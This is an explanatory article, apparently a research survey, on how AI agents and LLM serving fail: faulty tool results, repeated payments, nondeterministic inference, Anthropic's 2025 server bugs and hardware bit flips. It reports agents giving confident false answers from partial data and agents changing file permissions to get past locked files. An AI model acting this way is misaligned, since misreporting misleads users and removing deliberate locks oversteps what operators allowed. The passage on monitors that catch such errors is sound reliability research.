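In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. To test whether the data caused such answers, Kaynar and colleagues injected faults at the same point in each task and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

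The two tests probably give different results because they grade different things. Gupta checks the final state of the system, such as whether a booking exists, while Kaynar and colleagues check what the agent tells the user. Kraishan points out that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error may change its report but not the state. τ-bench also grades the final state of a database, so a good score there doesn't rule out false reports.

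Kraishan measured how often agents reported a problem with a tool's result. They did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had succeeded. Kraishan adds that in ToolMaze, the 270-tool test set from *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery also fell most after errors without a warning. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77, and most failures again came from agents confidently using wrong results.

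Simple instructions do little about this. Kraishan told two models to check every result, and they noticed no more errors than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. This reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't help with incomplete data, because the agents had no reason to think they were inventing anything.

Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that combines a second, stronger model with checks in ordinary code, such as whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool's output. False answers fell to 10.8%, but with incomplete data they fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total computed from half the rows is consistent with everything the agent received. To catch this error, the monitor needs outside information, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

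### Repeating an action and recovering from an interruption

Agents also take actions that change things, such as making payments, and a lost reply can then be expensive. Suppose an agent tries to pay a €500 invoice, and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the bank received the request, so it may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the invoice unpaid if it assumes that the payment went through.

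An action is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a booking to "cancelled" is idempotent, but transferring €500 is not. A bank can make transfers idempotent by accepting a unique key with each one and ignoring any later request with the same key.

It doesn't tell the agent whether it has paid. Suppose the agent's program crashes just after the transfer. When it restarts, it may have no record of the payment, so it may create a new key and pay again, or leave the invoice marked as unpaid. Recovery takes several further steps:

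1. Before it sends the payment, the program writes the amount and the key to a log that survives a crash.
2. After a restart, it finds the unfinished entry and asks the bank whether a payment with that key exists. Engineers call this reconciliation.
3. If the payment exists, the program marks the invoice as paid. If the bank confirms that it doesn't, the program sends it again with the same key.
4. If the bank can't say, the program leaves the entry open and alerts a person.

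Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this difference in November 2026 using support tickets, alerts and case records rather than payments. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them with ten types of fault, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The counts were the same on both systems.

| Version of the program | Actions performed more than once | Outcome unclear after a crash |
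|---|---|---|
| No keys or log of actions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Keys and log, no reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Keys, log and reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The second version never repeated an action, but after each crash it could not establish what had happened. A payment service that answers a repeated key with the original result would let the agent find out by resending the request with the same key, but only while both the service and the agent still have the key.

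Some actions were safe even without keys. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the simplest versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but never repeated a change that required the case to be in a particular state first. An instruction such as "Pay this invoice if it is still unpaid" gives the same protection, as long as the bank or accounting system checks the condition itself.

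This protection was slow, with the full version handling about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without a stored record, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The pattern matters more than the exact counts, because Xu built all the versions and the target system, and the 96 responses contained only 42 different actions.

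### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Some tests of AI agents use realistic errors. When Kaynar and colleagues deny access to a file, the operating system itself returns the error. The timing of failures is usually less realistic. Rabanser and colleagues, like Gupta, decide separately for each call whether it fails, whereas a real outage makes every call fail for minutes. If calls fail independently 20% of the time, the first attempt and three retries all fail in only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of cases, but during a ten-minute outage, four attempts within a few seconds all fail.

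Programs therefore usually wait longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, and give up after a fixed number of attempts. The limit also protects the service from excess requests. If 1,000 agents each retry three times during an outage, an already overloaded server receives 4,000 requests instead of 1,000. Waymo's remote assistants similarly received too many requests during the power cut.

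Format changes are also milder in tests than in practice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leave out database migrations and new interface versions. *SSCBench* (2026) identifies another problem with these tests. After an injected error, a later call may show the agent the correct value, perhaps too late, or no call may ever show it. Two runs can therefore have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent had a chance to notice the mistake.

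Fault injection estimates how likely a fault is to cause a failure, but operators need their own logs to know how often each fault occurs. At the rates Kaynar and colleagues report, a service with 20 timeouts and one incomplete response per 1,000 tasks should expect about 3.3 false answers from those faults, compared with about 7.8 for a service with one timeout and 20 incomplete responses.

### The model or the software around it?

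Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds (the software around a model) and found that changing the scaffold alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Starace did not deliberately break any tools, however. With broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues found larger differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in 19% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 68%, while the monitor raised the average for all four agents from 46% to 56%.

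The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in false answers, and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, so the difference is weak evidence that the model is unimportant.

Every version of the software in Xu's test received the same model responses, so differences in how they handled repeated actions came from the software. The software also determined whether limits on an agent's actions were enforced. A program that checked authorisation before sending an action blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measurable loss of speed, while the program without this check let all 100 through. A better model can't recover a record that nobody kept, so I think operators should put retries, spending limits and logs in ordinary code.

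A better model helps more when the agent has to find another way to finish the task. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of files they could not open, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Changing a permission is useful if somebody set it by mistake, but an administrator may have locked the file on purpose. The better an agent is at getting around obstacles, the more important it is for the operator to decide in advance which ones it may remove.

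## How do rounding and serving software change a model's answers?

Another layer of software, beneath the scaffold, runs the model's arithmetic on a server and shares that server among many users. Even with good weights and working chips, a model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. The cause may be the number format, the load on the server, or the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip.

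### Three numbers in two orders

Many models calculate in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, so its values between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In the 32-bit format (FP32), both orders give the same result for these three numbers.

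Rounding to the nearest point on a grid of step Δ changes a value by at most Δ/2. Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarse grid so that each can be stored in 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory. If a layer's weights lie between −0.75 and 0.75, a 4-bit grid has 16 values with 15 steps between them, so Δ = 1.5/15 = 0.1 and each weight may be off by up to 0.05. With 8 bits, the maximum error is about 0.003. A single unusual weight of 7.5 would stretch the 4-bit grid to cover −7.5 to 7.5 in steps of 1, and every ordinary weight would be rounded to −0.5 or 0.5. Engineers therefore often give each small group of weights its own grid.

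A layer multiplies its inputs xᵢ by weights and adds up the products, so rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ shifts the sum by at most (Δ/2)·Σ|xᵢ|. With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and Δ = 0.1, the maximum shift is about 205. Most of the errors cancel, though. If they are independent and spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their total has a standard deviation of Δ√(4,096/12), or about 1.8.

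Each layer also passes on the errors it receives. If every layer adds an error of at most ε and amplifies incoming errors by at most a factor L, the error after layer k satisfies

eₖ ≤ L·eₖ₋₁ + ε

If each layer adds a rounding error of at most ε and multiplies the error it receives by at most L, the total error after fifty layers is at most 50ε when L = 1 and about 45,000ε when L = 1.2. Actual errors are usually far smaller than these worst-case bounds.

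### How a busy server changes a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same bits each time.

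The size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, varies. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two processors that has to add four numbers for one request. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the sum to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, the GPU can keep both processors busy without splitting any sums, so it computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding therefore differs even though the request is the same. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which no individual user can see.

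Rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware or batch setting, "have" was more likely, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers then diverged. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most hardly matched again.

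Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so this split was harmless, but two tokens can also be nearly tied in the middle of a calculation, where the choice between them could change the result.

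### How much accuracy varies

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, for a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and an ordinary one (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). FP16 is a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
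|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, AIME (30 problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Reasoning model, MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary model, AIME | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Ordinary model, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Reasoning models write very long answers, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's BF16 answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

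The 9.15-point variation is large because AIME is a very small test. A model with an even chance of solving each of 30 problems would vary by about 9.1 points from run to run anyway, but by only 2.2 points on 500 problems. Changing the number of GPUs or the batch size therefore has roughly the same effect as drawing a new random answer. These figures measure how unstable a score is, not how much accuracy the model loses through rounding.

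As with conformal coverage, an average can hide a real loss. If quantization lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points on the hardest tenth of its tasks and doesn't change it on the rest, overall accuracy falls by just one point. A fair test of a low-precision model therefore has to report accuracy on the hard tasks separately.

Calculating everything in FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Both methods make the rounding errors too small to change the model's choice between most closely tied tokens, but the order of the sums can still vary.

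### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab instead used GPU kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the GPU can no longer divide each batch in the fastest way.

| Test | Normal | Batch-invariant | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
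| 1,000 short answers | 26 s | 42 s | 1.6× | Thinking Machines Lab |
| 11 requests at once | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s | 2.2× | Gond and colleagues |
| One token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 4.6× | Zhao and colleagues |

The tests used different models and software, so the slowdowns are not directly comparable. Thinking Machines Lab had also put little effort into speed. In the second test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but the slower kernels delayed all 11.

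Two other methods get the same result with less delay. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then fill every batch up to 256 places with dummy entries, so that the batch size stays constant and the GPU can keep using its fast kernels. This cut the 88.4 ms to 32.6 ms. The method suits a busy server, because with only one active request, padding to more than 64 places was slower than using batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues let the model generate tokens at full speed and recheck them in blocks of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the model returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't have to be repeatable skip the check.

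Some "deterministic" settings do not always make a model's scores repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, each in two configurations. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations produced scores that matched bit for bit in every test. With another small model, Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches, for example when the server split a long prompt into pieces or reused stored results from an earlier request. These mismatches need not change any words in the answer, but a fixed batch order is evidently not enough to prevent them, because servers vary other things as well. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a machine-checked proof of repeatability. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it was slower than the normal modes of both programs.

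### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Faults in serving software can do more harm than rounding alone. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own adjustments.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take a million tokens of input. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same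 server as the first. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed it on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, while work on Amazon's was still under way.

The second bug was a wrong setting introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

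The third bug began with rounding. Claude calculated its token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some of the operations to FP32 to save time, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, suppose one step finds a maximum probability of 0.4006 in FP32, and the next looks for a token with at least that probability among values stored in BF16. The same token is stored there as 0.4004, so it is excluded. Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and had added a workaround.

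In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. To save time, the TPUs used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic did not report what share of requests the second or third bug affected.

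### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. The benchmarks did not show the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The scores were also too noisy to reveal small faults. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone moves its score by about 1.8 points. A fault that ruins 0.8% of its answers lowers the score by only 0.6 points. A routing fault may not affect the score if the test requests never pass through the production servers, so Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on those servers.

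User complaints were a better signal but hard to interpret. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

### Later investigations

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. The team removed some older hardware that scored slightly worse in tests, and it found a bug in token selection that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

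In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product and says the servers that run the model were unaffected. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later that month a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. In April, an instruction to keep answers short made the code worse. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem, and the company found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Users could not have told from the symptoms whether the servers, the product or the model was at fault.

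The Chinese company Zhipu AI had a problem more like the serving faults of 2025. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, its GLM-5 models produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters in complex programming tasks when demand was high.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies that run the model can also introduce faults. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests with reference scores that the company released so that users can check whether a provider runs its open Kimi models correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* used an earlier version of such tests to examine Kimi K2's tool calls. It recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates, which turn a conversation into input text.

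### Is bitwise repeatability worth its cost?

Repeatability is most useful to engineers looking for a fault. Anthropic's third bug was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers can rerun a calculation to find a bad chip if healthy chips give identical results, down to the last bit.

Consistent rounding can also help in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has generated, and if the generating and training programs round differently, the answers seem to come from a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a model's performance collapsed partway through such training. Making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

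Repeatability is of limited use for comparing models. A score on 30 problems that is identical on every run is still only one sample, and another batch size might have produced a different score. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many random runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 when only one run is possible. Guarantees of repeatability are also narrow. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software and number format, so an upgrade may change the answers again.

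A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still compute something other than what the model's designers intended. A server with the wrong settings could give every user the same bad answer every time.

If making answers repeatable halves a server's speed, the operator needs about twice as many chips for the same traffic. This is hard to justify for ordinary conversations, where few people care whether Feynman's birthplace appears as Queens or New York City. It is much easier to justify for debugging, audits and checks of new software, especially if the server can make only those requests repeatable, as the method of Gond and colleagues does.

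## How do chips fail, and what does one wrong bit do to a trained model?

Rounding changes a number slightly, but a faulty chip can turn it into almost any other number. Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault occurs once. For example, a high-energy particle can pass through a memory cell and leave enough electric charge to flip the bit. The cell is undamaged and works normally once the computer writes a new value to it. A permanent fault stays, as when a manufacturing defect or years of wear leave a wire stuck at 0 or 1. An intermittent fault comes and goes on the same device. A slightly slow circuit may finish its calculations in time when the chip is cool, but too late when the chip is hot or its supply voltage is low.

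*Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) also lists small manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. According to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shrinking transistors and falling voltages also make modern GPUs more prone to transient faults. Makers lower the voltage to save energy. The energy a logic gate needs to switch grows with the square of the voltage (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026, *Fault-tolerant foundation models*), so a 10% lower voltage saves about 19% of that energy.

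### How error-correcting codes repair memory

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits next to the data. For example, three check bits x, y and z can protect four data bits a, b, c and d. The memory sets x so that the group (a, b, d, x) contains an even number of ones. It sets y and z the same way for the groups (a, c, d, y) and (b, c, d, z). If c later flips, the groups containing y and z will have an odd number of ones, while the group containing x will still have an even number. Only c belongs to exactly those two groups, so the memory can flip it back.

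If c and d both flip, only x's group is odd, and the memory would wrongly treat x as the flipped bit. An eighth bit, set so that the total number of ones is even, lets the memory detect such double errors but not repair them.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU memory typically has 16 check bits for every 256 data bits. With those 16 bits, a common code repairs any single wrong bit and detects any two wrong bits and about 99.6% of larger errors. Another code repairs up to eight wrong bits in the same byte, but misses more of the errors it can't repair.

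Larger bursts defeat both codes. In HBM3, a type of memory stacked in layers beside the GPU, one worn driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once. HBM3 also has its own code, which repairs up to 16 neighbouring bits.

ECC in memory doesn't protect the arithmetic circuits. If a faulty multiplier calculates 2 × 3 = 7, the memory stores 7 with matching check bits, so every later check passes. An error like this, which raises no alarm, is called silent data corruption.

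### What one flipped bit does to a number

The bfloat16 format stores 0.5 as 1.0 × 2⁻¹, with 126, or 01111110 in binary, in the exponent field.

| Flipped bit of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

If we number the exponent bits from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), turning bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to the exponent and so multiplies the value by

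2^(2^j)

Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 for bit 0, 256 for bit 3 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bit 7. Changing the bit from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. The rule fails if the new exponent field is all zeros or all ones, because these patterns have special meanings. For instance, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 gives infinity.

The top exponent bit of a floating-point number is 0 only when the number's magnitude is below 2, so flipping any other single bit leaves a small number below 2. Most weights in a neural network are small, so only one of their 16 bits can make them enormous if it flips.

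### How a wrong value fades or spreads

Some errors don't change a network's answer even when they change values that it uses. Many image networks replace every negative intermediate value with zero, so an error that makes a negative value more negative has no effect. The network then picks the label with the highest score, so an error in a score doesn't change the label if it is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores.

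Language models rescale their intermediate values in every layer, which limits a huge error but can shrink the correct values almost to zero. Suppose a layer produces 4,096 values of size 1, and a fault raises one of them to a million. A common method of rescaling divides each value by the root mean square of all of them, here about 15,600. The faulty value becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.00006, so the next layer receives almost none of the original information.

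Researchers first studied such errors mainly in image networks. A 2017 study by Li and others, cited by Chai and colleagues, examined how number formats, bit positions and layers affect the spread of errors. Other researchers published two tools in 2020 and 2021. PyTorchFI changes a network's weights or intermediate values, and NVBitFI flips bits in the instructions of programs running on real GPUs.

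Ko and colleagues compared an image network, ResNet-50, with two language models by flipping random bits in their weights and intermediate values. At one flip per billion bits, ResNet-50 was as accurate as before, but Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing. Size probably explains part of this difference. Llama has about 300 times as many weights, so the same rate flips about 300 times as many weight bits.

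They also flipped only top exponent bits in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. With an average of 1.5 flips per trial, the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing in 10 of 100 trials, so roughly one such flip in 15 ruined the model. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until the flip rate reached about one in 100,000.

### Faults while a language model is answering

Chai and colleagues used NVBitFI to flip bits in tests of six small language models. On average, one flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of doing this, eight flips would do so in 1 − 0.783⁸ = 86% of runs, so the flips apparently didn't make each other's effects much worse.

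Many of these runs crashed. GPU instructions also calculate memory addresses, and an address with a flipped bit often points outside the memory the program is allowed to use. The GPU then stops the program. A crash is usually safer than a silent error because the operator can see it and run the request again.

Silent errors came mainly from the top exponent bit. Flipping it in a 32-bit register silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. In one run, a flip multiplied 0.2 by 2¹²⁸, as expected, turning it into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

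Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three larger models on 13 sets of tasks, flipping one bit per trial. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points on any set, but the average again obscures larger drops from flips in the top exponent bit. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84% without faults, 63% when the flip hit that bit, and above 80% when it hit any other bit.

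The type of fault mattered most in long answers. A flipped weight stays wrong for every later token, whereas a wrong intermediate value affects later text only if it changes a token or the stored context. On a programming test, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. With a fault during prompt processing, they averaged 40.2% if it hit an intermediate value and 38.2% if it hit a weight. Weight faults did less harm in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, because many of the faults hit weights that were not in use.

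Huang and colleagues rank the number formats from most to least resilient as integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Flipping the top of float16's five exponent bits turns 0.5 into 32,768, compared with 1.7 × 10³⁸ in float32 or bfloat16. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip changes a weight by at most about the largest weight the format can represent at its scale. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16, but a random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the top one, compared with 1 in 16 for bfloat16. This advantage may vanish in real memory, because each float32 number has twice as many bits that can flip.

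The two studies differ on which layers are weakest. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four most sensitive, probably because few later layers remain to dampen an error. The extra loss was only one or two points, however. Chai and colleagues found the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B far more vulnerable than the rest. They used different models and counted any changed token as an error, even if the answer was still right. An operator who wants to protect only the weakest layers therefore needs to test their own model.

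### What broken circuits produce

Most of these experiments flip one random bit at a time. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated part of a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) to see what broken circuits do. In each run, they held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs and compared the output with a healthy chip's. The work took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Another 28,000 ended in an alarm or a hung program.

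| Wrong value in the output | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

The zeros came mostly from faults in control circuits. If such a fault prevents a calculation, the output memory keeps the zeros it started with. In a program that reuses memory, old results might remain instead and be harder to recognise.

Fewer than 40% of the wrong values with flipped bits had only one flipped bit, whereas a study of CPUs had reported 72% to 98%. Flips were rarer in the exponent than in the fraction. Control faults often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, and wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every 8th or 16th position.

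Treating a chip fault as a single random bit flip therefore understates how many values can go wrong, since a broken control circuit can change thousands. It also overstates how badly each value is changed, because a random flip in bfloat16 hits an exponent bit half the time, while the simulated faults mostly spared the exponent. Software that checks only for infinities and "not a number" would miss 99% of the wrong values, although it might still catch a fault that corrupts thousands of values if one of them is infinite.

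Tung and colleagues studied only permanent faults, so single flips may still be a reasonable model of particle strikes on memory. Their percentages also count wrong values rather than faults, so a fault that corrupts half the output affects them far more than one that changes a single number.

### Limiting the range of values

The simplest protection against enormous values is to limit them. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes Ranger, a method that records how large the values in each layer become when the network runs on normal data, then adds limits to selected layers. If normal values never exceed 12, Ranger replaces 1.7 × 10³⁸ with 12. A tighter limit stops more errors but also cuts off some correct values, which lowers accuracy.

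Range limits are well suited to catching exponent flips in memory. But they can't detect a zero or any other wrong value within the normal range, so they would miss much of the damage that Tung and colleagues found.

RangeGuard, a method by Ko and colleagues, applies the same idea to ECC. It uses the 16 check bits to protect a short label for the range of each number instead of the number itself. If the label shows that a number has left its range, the memory replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. One version can handle 64 wrong bits in a block of 256. In a simulation, it slowed a GPU by 0.008%. But it leaves small errors uncorrected and restores large ones only approximately, so program code and memory addresses still need ordinary ECC.

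### Checking the arithmetic

Repeating every calculation at least doubles the work. The copies should also run on different circuits, because a circuit with a permanent fault may give the same wrong result each time.

A checksum is cheaper for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. Suppose the GPU multiplies

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this row of sums by the second matrix gives 62 and 72, which are also the column sums of the correct result. If a fault replaces 50 with 0, the second column adds up to 22 instead of 72.

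The check adds one row to the multiplication. With 256 rows this is about 0.4% more arithmetic, but with a single row it doubles the arithmetic. Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a working chip, so the program has to ignore small differences and will miss errors of that size.

Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by protecting only the layers where errors did the most harm. They also tried generating the first token of each answer twice, because in multiple-choice tests that token usually decides the answer.

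| Protection | Benefit | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of everything | Detects differences | 2× the work | Tung and colleagues |
| Three copies of everything | Corrects one wrong copy | 3× the work | Tung and colleagues |
| Checksums on selected layers | Avoids 80–90% of the accuracy loss | Checks on about 31% of the matrix work | Huang and colleagues |
| First token generated twice | Detects 82% of harmful faults | 3.4% longer wait for the first token | Huang and colleagues |

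Another of their proposals, using 8-bit integers in the most vulnerable layers, is harder to justify. On the yes-or-no questions, it raised Phi's accuracy under faults from 79.35% to 81.74%, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 84.00% to 82.93%. The gain outweighs the loss only if faults affect more than about 31% of answers, and a chip with that fault rate needs replacing.

McCourt and colleagues instead train models to tolerate faults. They imagine a low-voltage chip that detects its own errors by comparing remainders. For example, 17 and 23 leave remainders of 3 and 2 when divided by 7, so their product must leave 3 × 2 = 6. The correct product, 391, leaves 6, but a wrong result of 395 would leave 3. When a check fails, the chip discards a block of four products, which has the same effect as setting four values to zero.

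In simulations, ordinary models deteriorated quickly under such faults. Models trained with the faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training, but they needed more training data. The largest model tested had about a billion weights, and McCourt and colleagues estimate that testing one with 100 billion would take about 100 million GPU-hours.

### AI chips in a proton beam

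Several companies want to run AI on solar-powered satellites, where radiation causes far more hardware faults than on the ground. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 GPU has trained a small language model in orbit. Manufacturers can harden chips against radiation, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind.

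In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary chip, Google's Trillium TPU, in a 67 MeV proton beam. They expect a well-shielded satellite in low orbit to receive about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) per year, or 750 rad in five years. The chip's memory first behaved irregularly at 2,000 rad, and radiation caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested.

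Transient errors were more frequent. The chip produced about one silent error per 17 rad, or about nine a year in orbit. About every 44 rad, or three to four times a year, the memory produced an error that ECC detected but couldn't correct. Some wrong results appeared without any reported memory error, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute most silent errors to the arithmetic circuits and the small memories on the processor.

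These rates depend heavily on the assumed dose. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) assumes about 1,000 rad per year for a different satellite design. At that rate, the same chip would make a silent error about every six days, and after two years its memory would have received the dose at which irregularities first appeared. The paper also cites NASA tests in which ordinary GPUs survived 6,000 rad but sometimes had to be restarted.

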